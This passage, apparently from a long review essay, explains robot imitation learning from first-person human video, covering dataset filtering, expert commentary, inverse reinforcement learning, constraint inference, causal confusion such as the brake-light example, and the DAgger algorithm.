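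The same filters probably remove a good deal of footage of people thinking. An electrician might open a box, read a wiring diagram on a phone for twenty seconds and connect the brown wire to the left terminal. The software may flag the phone as a screen and cut the reading. If the diagram is on the wall and the electrician's hands are down, the rule about hands may cut the reading instead. The filters could also remove footage of someone stepping back to see whether a cabinet is level or waiting for a motor to cool. This is an inference from the pipeline's rules, not a finding by Amirian and colleagues.

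Losing this footage changes what a policy can learn from the remaining actions. The diagram was part of the observation o while the electrician was reading it, but after the cut it is part of the hidden state z, along with the electrician's private thoughts. If another electrician with a different diagram connects the same wire to the right terminal, the two-wire problem returns, even though the camera originally recorded the information needed to solve it.

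The filters leave at least some instrument checks in the dataset, such as the watchmaker's test with meter probes. The release also keeps the start and end times of segments from the same recording, so a researcher can see that there is a gap and how long it lasted, but not what happened in it. A short label in place of each cut, such as "reads a document, 20 seconds", would show that the worker stopped to check something without revealing what the document said.

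Filtering for picture quality may have a similar drawback. *Ego Guidance* first filtered Ego4D for clips with a steady camera, which reduced 3,976 hours to 1,893. This was reasonable for manipulation training, because hand movements are hard to follow in shaky video, but it may also have removed some of the deliberate head movements that LIME and ActiveScale learn from.

### What expert commentary adds

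*Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) adds far more explanation to the video. The researchers filmed 740 people, from beginners to experts, cooking, repairing bicycles, performing health procedures, climbing, dancing, and playing music or sport. Each person wore Aria glasses while four or five other cameras filmed from the side. The researchers hired 52 experienced coaches and teachers to comment on the recordings. Each expert watched a video once without speaking, then again, pausing about seven times a minute to explain what was good or bad. They could draw on the picture, and they rated each performance from 1 to 10. Two to five experts assessed each video, producing 117,812 spoken comments in all.

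The comments give a standard for judging the movements, which the video lacks. In one example, an expert gives a dancer 5 out of 10 and explains that the arms should be straight in front at shoulder height but are starting to dip. Ordinary behavioural cloning would treat the dipping arms as correct. An engineer could use the rating to give that recording less weight, and a model might learn from the comment what to change.

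Experts' comments also show which details matter. Grauman and colleagues had other annotators write short descriptions of every visible action, such as someone picking up a wrench. Those descriptions give every action about the same importance. An expert watching a basketball player ignores most of what is visible and praises the footwork and the raised head. Such comments are closer to what a robot needs to identify which parts of a movement it can safely change.

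But the experts were watching someone else. The same basketball expert adds, "He already knows where he's going to go." That may well be right, but it is a coach's inference about what the player was thinking, based on the same video everyone else can see. The commentary also can't supply what the cameras never filmed. The health recordings include people taking COVID tests, and to protect their privacy, the guidelines told them to throw the test away before the result was visible. The footage can therefore show how to perform the test but not how anyone responds to the result.

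The commentary is also slow to produce. It took the experts more than 6,000 hours. Amirian and colleagues put the first-person part of the collection at 221 hours, so the experts spent about 27 hours for each hour of first-person video. At the same rate, the first release of HubEgo-100K would need about 275,000 hours of expert work.

To learn a worker's own reasons, someone has to ask the worker. Grauman and colleagues asked participants to explain what they were doing and why, usually while they did it. Only about a tenth of the recordings include these explanations, because the researchers expected people to work more slowly while talking and wanted most recordings to show uninterrupted performance.

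## Can goals and constraints be worked out from behaviour alone?

Few recordings include the worker's own explanation, so software that could work out people's goals from their actions would be very useful. Control engineers studied a version of this problem in the 1960s, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought it into machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

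A robot with the right reward could work out its own movements. If its reward reflected the electrician's goals of a working socket and no shocks, it could hold the meter in a gripper, work in a different room, and perhaps respond sensibly to a reading it had never seen.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell describe a task as a set of situations, or states, with a choice of actions in each. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. V(s) is the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the expert can expect to collect from there onwards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for a reward that depends only on the state. The expert's action a* is a best choice when

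Σ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every action a

The expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. An algorithm can test a proposed reward by computing the values it implies and checking that this inequality holds in every state.

Far too many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because every state then has a value of zero and the two sides are always equal. If nothing matters to the electrician, testing the terminals is as good a choice as any other. Ng and Russell broke the tie by choosing the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but the designers chose it rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

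Most later methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. This rules out the zero reward, which would predict that electricians act at random. Even so, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no amount of data can rule out a change to the reward called potential shaping:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each state a number, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one reward gives 10 points for a working socket, and another gives the same 10 points but also adds 3 when the cover comes off and subtracts 3 when it goes back on. If we ignore the discount, every job that starts and ends with the cover on earns the same total under both rewards. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which action is best.

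Other ambiguities can cause serious errors when the learner moves to a new setting. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave the expert's behaviour the same. One such change involves actions with uncertain results. For example, an expert might press a cable clip that clicks into place half the time and otherwise stays loose. One possible reward gives 4 points for a click and none for a loose clip, and another does the reverse. Pressing earns 2 points on average under both, so both predict the same behaviour if nothing later depends on the result. But if a robot gets clips that click 90 per cent of the time, pressing earns an average of 3.6 points under the first reward and 0.4 under the second.

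Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward for acting in a state could be almost anything if the probabilities of an action's outcomes there differ between the old setting and the new one. The proof applies only to rewards that depend on how an action turns out, but many real goals do. This makes the embodiment gap harder to cross, because a gripper drops things, slips and jams with different probabilities from a hand.

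The expert's behaviour also barely constrains the reward in states the expert never visits. About the only restriction is that going there mustn't look better than what the expert did. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for states the expert visits with probability zero. For example, if no recording includes a reading of 230 volts, a reward can fit every recording perfectly and still give ten points for gripping a live wire.

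An ambiguous reward would not matter if every reward that fits the demonstrations led to the same good behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this idea, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes spent and scratches left on the wall. If the expert and the robot both average ten minutes and one scratch, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without finding the true reward. The guarantee covers only the listed features and the setting of the demonstrations, so it wouldn't cover an electric shock that nobody had listed.

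### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume that the expert is good at getting what they want, apart from some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take or keeping a habit after the reason for it has gone. Software that treats a mistake as a choice will infer the wrong goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) concludes that software can't learn people's goals and their mistakes together from behaviour without further assumptions.

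1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and bad habit. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π.
2. Watching the person can reveal π at most.
3. For any reward at all, some planner produces π from it, so π alone excludes no reward.
4. Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward doesn't help, because several absurd combinations are about as simple as any can be.
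5. The combination that a sensible observer would choose is probably more complicated, because it has to describe the person's particular biases.
6. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and observation alone can't supply them.

The observer in this argument has much more information than a head camera provides, because π covers what the electrician would do in every situation, including at a reading of 230 volts. Even someone who could predict the electrician perfectly would not know what the electrician wanted from those predictions alone.

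Any reward can fit the observed behaviour, π, and the proof is short. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will match that behaviour whether the reward favours safety, danger or nothing at all.

The usual defence against explanations like this is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must together reproduce π, so their program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one for π itself. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum. In one, the electrician wants nothing and behaves this way anyway. In another, the electrician wants only to perform these exact actions, and gets one point for each action that matches π and none for any other. This reward is very close to the loss that behavioural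 cloning minimises.

Suppose the true explanation is that the electrician wants to avoid shocks and plans well. Reversing both parts gives an electrician who wants a shock and always picks the worst way of getting one. The two explanations predict identical behaviour, and their programs differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples but don't prove it. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, more for chocolate than for wine, so a full description of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But choosing the simplest explanation still fails in any ordinary language, because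 the mirror-image explanation is always about as short as the true one.

They also give an example in which the explanation depends on the planner's beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have it, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he does. The two goals are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Most of us could tell which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a lot about how people act on what they know.

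### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions. An engineer could try to build similar assumptions into a robot.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well software could infer goals from behaviour with only a few assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and half of them also made partly random choices. The software had to learn both how each demonstrator planned and where the rewards were. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward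 an agent could collect using what the software had learned.

Two assumptions made this possible. The software assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks. It also assumed that the demonstrator is fairly competent, by starting from a planner trained to be optimal. With both assumptions, the agent collected 86 per cent of the maximum on average. Without the second, it collected 3 per cent. Software that assumed the demonstrator was optimal, and didn't adjust that assumption to fit the behaviour, collected only 67 per cent.

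A fairly mild assumption can therefore make a very large difference. But the demonstrators were simulated, with programmed biases, and the neural network was a rather crude planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact calculation that assumed optimality earned 98 per cent, about ten points more than the learned planner.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a richer assumption, that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This would explain many mistakes, such as those an electrician makes by following a habit to save the effort of planning. A choice made after a long pause would be stronger evidence of a real preference. The assumption would rule out an electrician who wants a shock and always fails to get one, because planning carefully for the opposite of what one wants saves no effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this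 idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it ties human goals too closely to those of evolution, although someone could assume limited attention without making any claim about evolution.

### What infants make of a failed action

Very young children seem to bring assumptions of this kind to actions they have never seen before. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do something with an object. In one task, the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong, but it fell to the table each time. Other children saw the adult succeed, and control groups saw neither the success nor the failed attempts. When the children got the objects, those who had seen only failures completed the intended action about as often as those who had seen it done, even though copying the adult's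 movements exactly would have failed.

The children may have inferred the goal from the objects themselves, since a loop that keeps falling beside a prong is a strong hint. Meltzoff's second experiment partly addresses this by using a mechanical device that traced the same movements as the adult had. *Understanding Intentions and Goals*, from the University of Washington institute I-LABS, gives the example of an adult or a machine failing to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. Children who watched the machine did not go on to produce the intended action. The motion was the same, so the difference probably came from what they assumed about what was moving. They may also have found a machine less worth copying.

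Children may also consider why someone uses a particular method, although the evidence for this is more contested. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched a woman switch on a light panel with her forehead. The infants used their own heads if her hands had been resting on the table, but used their hands if she had been holding a cloth around herself as if she were cold. The usual interpretation is that infants assumed she had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but that she used it only because she had to when they were busy.

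*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* repeated this result and then altered it in ways the usual interpretation doesn't predict. With the woman's hands free, 10 of 14 infants used their heads, compared with 4 of 14 when her hands were occupied. But when the experimenters let infants get used to the sight of her occupied hands beforehand, 11 of 15 copied the head movement, even though she still had a reason not to use her hands. When they added a distraction to the version with free hands, only 8 of 15 copied it. These results suggest that the cloth may simply have drawn the infants' attention away from the unusual movement.

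Other researchers have proposed that infants copy an action more readily when their own posture matches the adult's and the action has an interesting effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind this proposal can be explained in other ways. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found that infants could copy the head movement from memory, but found no sign that they had reasoned about it. The difference between free and occupied hands has appeared more than once, but it isn't good evidence that infants understand why someone chose a method. The failed-action study is better evidence that they look for a goal.

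A robot's VLA could acquire similar assumptions from its pretraining text, in which people often explain each other's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns learning from behaviour alone, and the VLA would have learned from text as well. It would start with the assumption that the person with the loop is trying to hang it up, as a toddler seems to.

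### Watching the same expert in different settings

More variety in the recordings can also narrow the range of possible rewards. In the clip example, watching the expert use both kinds of clip would quickly show whether they wanted the click. Skalse and colleagues expect combining data from several settings to reduce the ambiguity, and the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that it can. If the actions have different enough effects across the settings, a reward that explains the behaviour in all of them will also work in a new one, even if it isn't exactly the expert's own.

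The choice of settings matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid learns a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the second can learn a reward that fails in the first, even with unlimited teaching, because the second layout never forces a choice between certain features. Ten thousand hours of video from one factory could have the same weakness if the work there never requires a choice between speed and safety.

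Watching an expert in more settings cannot rule out the opposite goal, however. An electrician who wanted shocks but always chose the actions least likely to cause them would behave like a careful electrician in every building. More settings help only if the observer assumes that people are reasonably good at pursuing their goals. That assumption is easy to accept for skilled workers, so in practice the lack of varied settings is probably the bigger obstacle.

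### Inferring a constraint from an avoided shortcut

Experts follow some rules without weighing them against their other goals. A driver who keeps to the speed limit, for example, isn't constantly trading speed against a fine. Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed a way to infer such rules in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the goal is already known, such as crossing a room by a short route. If experts keep avoiding an option that would serve this goal better, something probably forbids it.

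The method compares how probable the recordings are with and without a proposed constraint. Suppose that experts can take one of two routes, and that the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(−2 × cost). The experts always take a route that costs 1.5 and never one that costs 1.0. Without a constraint, the probability of choosing the dearer route is

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.27

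If a constraint forbids the easier route, the probability of the demonstrated route rises to 1. Each demonstration is therefore about 3.7 times as probable with the constraint as without it. Five demonstrations together are about 710 times as probable, which is the unrounded ratio raised to the fifth power.

Now suppose the route they avoid has a cost of 2.0 and the one they take has a cost of 1.0. People would choose the lower-cost route 88 per cent of the time even without a constraint, so five demonstrations favour a constraint by only about 1.9 to 1. Matching the evidence from five demonstrations in the earlier case would take 52 demonstrations. Behaviour therefore gives clear evidence of a constraint only when people would otherwise have been likely to break it.

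Scobee and Sastry's algorithm applies this comparison to whole paths. It finds the constraint that would rule out the largest share of the paths people would otherwise take, without ruling out any recorded path. It adds that constraint and repeats the search until another constraint would barely improve the fit. The stopping rule is necessary because forbidding everything that isn't in the recordings would give the best fit.

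The first test used a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where agents had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints on squares, actions and features of the ground. But it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right had almost no reason to make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

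In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already learned how people crossed the same space when it was empty, so they knew which paths people avoided because of the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It also wrongly marked three places as forbidden, and it left parts of the obstacle unmarked because, given the constraints it had already found, people were unlikely to go there anyway.

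The 710 to 1 ratio compares only two explanations, a constraint and ordinary random choice. An expert may also avoid an easier option because they don't know about it, or because they think it is harder than it is. An electrician who has never heard of a faster connector looks the same as one who considers it unsafe. The method also needs demonstrations in which nobody breaks the rule, and work filmed in real factories may not meet that condition.

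Later versions relax some of the other requirements. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) handles actions with uncertain results and estimates how much risk the expert accepts. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement and tests it on a pendulum. This extension is meant to make the method usable on recordings of people moving.

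*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a system that infers constraints from safe demonstrations alone. The system learns from the demonstrations how actions change the world, then generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. It treats the expert's failure to choose that behaviour as a sign that it was forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, the system recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learned from unsafe examples.

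The equations behind this system also show why constraints without temptation are invisible. Let c be a number that is negative when the expert is safely inside a limit, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. Let λ measure how strongly the limit holds the expert back. For the best behaviour under a constraint,

λ × c = 0

If the expert stays well inside the limit, c is not zero, so λ must be zero. The constraint then disappears from the equations that describe the expert's behaviour, and the demonstrations look the same as they would without it.

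An inferred constraint may also be wrong for a robot even when it is right for the person. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods for inferring constraints tend to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not the failure itself. A driver avoids hitting trees, but also avoids being two metres from a tree at high speed, because the car can't stop in time. The size of the region the driver must avoid depends on the car's brakes. If a worker's hand can stop within 5 centimetres of a hot surface and a heavier robot arm needs 20, a limit learned from the worker will let the arm get too close.

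### What the electrician's recordings can reveal

Every circuit in the electricians' recordings is dead. A rule against touching live wires would exclude nothing these electricians could have done, so their behaviour is equally probable with or without it. The recordings therefore provide no evidence for or against the rule, however many there are. Generating tempting alternatives doesn't solve this, because a model trained only on dead circuits has no basis for generating examples with live ones.

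The electricians did pass up the shortcut of gripping the wires without testing them. Suppose skipping the test costs 1.0 in time and effort, and doing it costs 1.5. These are the same costs as in the route example, so five recordings favour a rule against touching untested wires by about 710 to 1. The rule is good, and a robot that learned it would always use the meter, but it could still grip the wires after a reading of 230 volts without breaking the rule.

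A recording of a live circuit would be far more informative. Suppose gripping the wires straight away carries a penalty of 1.0 for time and effort, and walking to the fuse box and testing again carries a penalty of 3.0. Without a constraint, an electrician would make that walk less than 2 per cent of the time, so a single recording of it favours a constraint by about 56 to 1. The algorithm could link the constraint to the voltage only if its designers had included the meter reading as something a constraint can depend on. Otherwise it might infer that this particular box was forbidden.

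## Why can a robot copy an expert accurately for the wrong reasons?

If an algorithm links the electrician's caution to a particular box rather than to the voltage that prompted it, it has mistaken something that happened to accompany the cause for the cause itself. Behavioural cloning can make the same mistake, and the resulting policy may still predict the expert's actions very accurately. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain the problem using a driver who brakes for pedestrians.

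### The brake light

Suppose two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

The rule "brake when the light is on" can look very accurate. For example, a driver might brake 20 times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 10 frames each time, with the light lagging one frame behind the brake. The rule is then wrong in the first frame of each braking episode, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes 40 errors, so the rule is right in 96 per cent of frames.

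A car using this rule never starts to brake, because it sets off with the light off and the light comes on only when the car brakes. On the road, it behaves exactly like a car with the rule "never brake", even though that rule is right in only 80 per cent of the recorded frames. A rule that brakes for every pedestrian, but starts three frames late each time, makes 60 errors and scores only 94 per cent. An engineer who chose between this rule and the first by their accuracy on the recording would choose the first, even though it never brakes on the road.

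De Haan and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to explain the source of the false connection. What the driver saw and did a moment ago affects both what is in view now and whether the light is on. The pedestrian in view affects whether the driver brakes now, but the light doesn't. The light and the braking are correlated only because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. Statisticians call a shared cause a confounder, and de Haan and colleagues call the light a nuisance variable.

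In the recording, the light is on in 200 frames, and the driver is braking in 180 of them. It is off in 800 frames, and the driver is braking in 20 of those:

P(brake | light on) = 0.9 and P(brake | light off) = 0.025

Now suppose that someone rewires the light so that it comes on at random. The driver ignores it and brakes as often as before:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.2

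The word "do" means that someone set the light instead of observing it. Behavioural cloning learns the first pair of probabilities. The second pair describes what the driver responds to, and the car needs this pair once its own actions control the light.

### When more information makes a policy worse

A policy with more information should be able to do at least as well as one with less, since it can ignore what it doesn't need. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Each task had two versions, with the same demonstrations and network design. In one version, the policy's input also included the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The other version left it out.

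All the policies learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly, including on demonstrations not used in training. Policies that weren't given the expert's previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

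The researchers planted the misleading clue in these tests. To show that the problem also arises when nobody plants one, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
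| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts driving it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The policy with the history predicted better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied a lot, so the exact ratio means little, but the policy with the history did worse on all three measures of driving.

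Prediction error on human recordings, such as EgoScale's, is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned the right reasons.

### Copycats and stuck cars

A policy that sees several recent frames can often work out what the expert did a moment ago, even if no indicator light shows it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action matches the driver in every frame except the one in which the driver sets off, but if it controlled the car, it would never move.

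Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when an expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can infer the earlier ones from its input. First-person video of manual work probably meets both conditions, because hands usually move smoothly and a few consecutive frames show their recent motion.

Recording at a higher frame rate can make the shortcut look better. In the brake-light example, repeating the driver's last action gives 40 errors in 1,000 frames, the same number as following the light. At ten times the frame rate, the same drive has 10,000 frames but still 40 errors, so the shortcut's accuracy rises from 96 to 99.6 per cent.

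Wen and colleagues looked for copying by training policies on six simulated bodies and measuring how well another network could predict each action from the previous nine. The policies were more predictable than the experts on all six. For the simulated humanoid, the error in predicting the policy's actions was about a fortieth of the error in predicting the expert's. The more predictable a policy was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

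*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fault, known as the inertia problem, in simulated cars whose policies took the car's speed as an input. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some cars stopped at a traffic light and never moved again.

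When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of trips that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data. Most of the best results came from policies trained on 10 hours. The additional hours came from a single simulated town and mostly showed more ordinary driving, with few moments that could have corrected the policy. This should concern companies that measure their collections in hours, although a collection that keeps adding new workers and workplaces may not have this problem.

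A car needs to know its speed to respond to traffic, so Codevilla and colleagues kept this misleading input but also trained the network to estimate speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual evidence. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised success from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. Hiding a misleading input can also make a policy rely on another one. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead.

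A robot electrician could get stuck in a similar way. People hold a meter's probes still while the reading settles, so a frame with still probes is usually followed by another. A policy that learned this pattern might never take the probes off the terminals.

### When the camera missed the reason

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian was visible, so the policy could have learned the right reason for braking. First-person video may not record the expert's reason. An electrician, for example, stops tightening a screw because of the resistance they feel, which the video doesn't record.

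As in the two-wire problem, the video lacks information the policy needs. If half the screws are firm at a certain moment and half need another quarter turn, but all the frames look the same, a policy that copies the electrician's behaviour perfectly will make the right choice only half the time. More video of the same kind can't improve it, because the errors come from this missing information and not from a misleading cue in the frames.

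*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a real example from driving research. Drones film motorway traffic from above, but the footage doesn't show the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified mathematical version of this example, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's visible behaviour earns 0.5 on average.

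They also worked out when a learner can match an expert despite hidden causes. Let X be the expert's action, Y the result, and Z some set of things that the robot can observe before it acts. Take the causal graph and remove the arrows leading out of X, so that the action no longer affects the result. The robot can match the expert if, in this altered graph,

Y ⊥ X | Z

This means that, once we know Z, knowing the action gives us no more information about the result. Any remaining connection between them would come from a hidden cause. If the condition holds, the robot can copy how the expert acts for each value of Z. If no such Z exists, we can't guarantee from the graph alone that any policy will match the expert, though the probabilities in the data sometimes make a match possible.

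According to this result, ordinary cloning works in principle if the robot can observe everything the expert acts on. The robot can also safely miss reasons that don't affect the outcome. For example, it doesn't need to know that an electrician used the left hand because the right elbow aches, if the connection is equally good with either hand. But resistance affects both when the electrician stops and whether the wire stays in place, so the robot needs some evidence of it.

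That evidence can be indirect. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns that aren't recorded in the training data. If the cameras show all the surrounding cars that determine whether a horn sounds, the learner can match the driver without hearing anything. If the side camera is missing, the learner scores 0.5 on average whatever it does, while the driver scores 1. A robot could similarly learn when to stop turning a screw if a gap under the screw's head reliably closed at the right resistance, but it would have no such visible clue to a damaged thread inside the terminal.

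Kumor and colleagues also show that later actions can sometimes make up for an earlier error. A robot that can't tell whether a screw is tight might tug the wire afterwards and tighten the screw again if the wire moves. This would fix a loose screw but not a stripped thread.

These results assume that someone already knows the causal graph, which would be hard to work out in a workshop. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) still make this assumption in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. In one of their simulated tasks, a four-legged robot crosses a maze while a hidden wind pushes it and disturbs its compass. Robots whose policies used the compass learned to turn with it, then walked into walls when the wind changed. The researchers could tell from the graph that they should leave the compass out.

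Choosing the right inputs wasn't enough on long tasks. Behavioural cloning with those inputs reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but only 71 per cent in a large one, because small errors accumulated and took the robot to places the expert had never been. Tagor and colleagues developed methods that also let the robot practise in the simulator, and these averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across all tasks. Passive video doesn't provide the graph or let the robot practise.

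*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) assumes instead that the effect of a hidden disturbance fades within a known number of steps. This may be reasonable for a gust of wind, but not for a damaged screw thread, which affects every turn.

### Is it causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the brake-light problem is a form of distribution shift made worse by feedback, and that "causal confusion" is the wrong name for it. A policy's actions change its next inputs, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where more mistakes are likely. A policy that relies on its own last action is especially vulnerable. If it brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again.

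They mainly argue that the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments had access to everything that mattered, including the previous action, which may be a confounder. With unlimited data covering every combination of circumstances, and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour, ordinary cloning would therefore learn the right rule. On this view, the policies failed because they had too little data or couldn't represent the expert well enough.

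Spencer and colleagues support this with experiments on standard simulated tasks, where plain behavioural cloning often did about as well as the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, cloning averaged 3,258 points, compared with the expert's 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some by de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better training and different networks. They concluded that the usual tests are too easy to reproduce the failures that people see on real robots.

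De Haan and colleagues agree that distribution shift is involved, but argue that it breaks the connection between the light and the braking, not the one between the pedestrian and the braking. A policy that uses only the true causes will therefore keep working when circumstances change. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy has to learn the right causal graph to predict how the expert would respond if someone changed part of the scene.

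Spencer and colleagues are more convincing about what the recordings contain. In the brake-light example, 40 of the 1,000 frames contradict the light, and a perfect pedestrian rule gets all 40 right. But those frames are only 4 per cent of the data, and Codevilla and colleagues' results show that adding more ordinary data doesn't necessarily help. De Haan and colleagues better explain why a policy that fits the other 96 per cent is so fragile.

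The disagreement matters less for the electrician. Both sides accept that a truly hidden cause, such as resistance, can make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues also accept that recordings aren't enough when a policy can't copy the expert exactly and may reach situations the expert never encountered. A reading of 230 volts is one such situation if every recorded circuit was dead. They say the learner then has to go back to the expert.

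### Going back to the expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed the best-known way of doing this, an algorithm called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and software records the situations it reaches.
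3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of these situations.
4. Engineers add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in testing.

Suppose the car with the brake-light rule drives for another 1,000 frames and meets 20 more pedestrians. It never brakes, so the light stays off. The expert marks 200 of these frames "brake", and the rule gets all of them wrong. When the 1,000 frames from the car's own failed drive are added to the original data, the rule's accuracy falls from 96 to 88 per cent, while a perfect pedestrian rule still scores 100.

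DAgger also limits how errors accumulate by training the policy on the situations it reaches itself. A policy with an error rate of ε in situations the expert reached can make up to about T²ε errors over a task of T steps, because one early mistake may lead to errors at every later step. If its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, it makes only Tε errors on average. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that means up to about 10 errors in the first case and an average of 0.1 in the second.

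However, the expert has to answer a lot of questions. De Haan and colleagues tried to reduce the number by asking only about situations that would separate one possible cause from another, a method they call targeted intervention.

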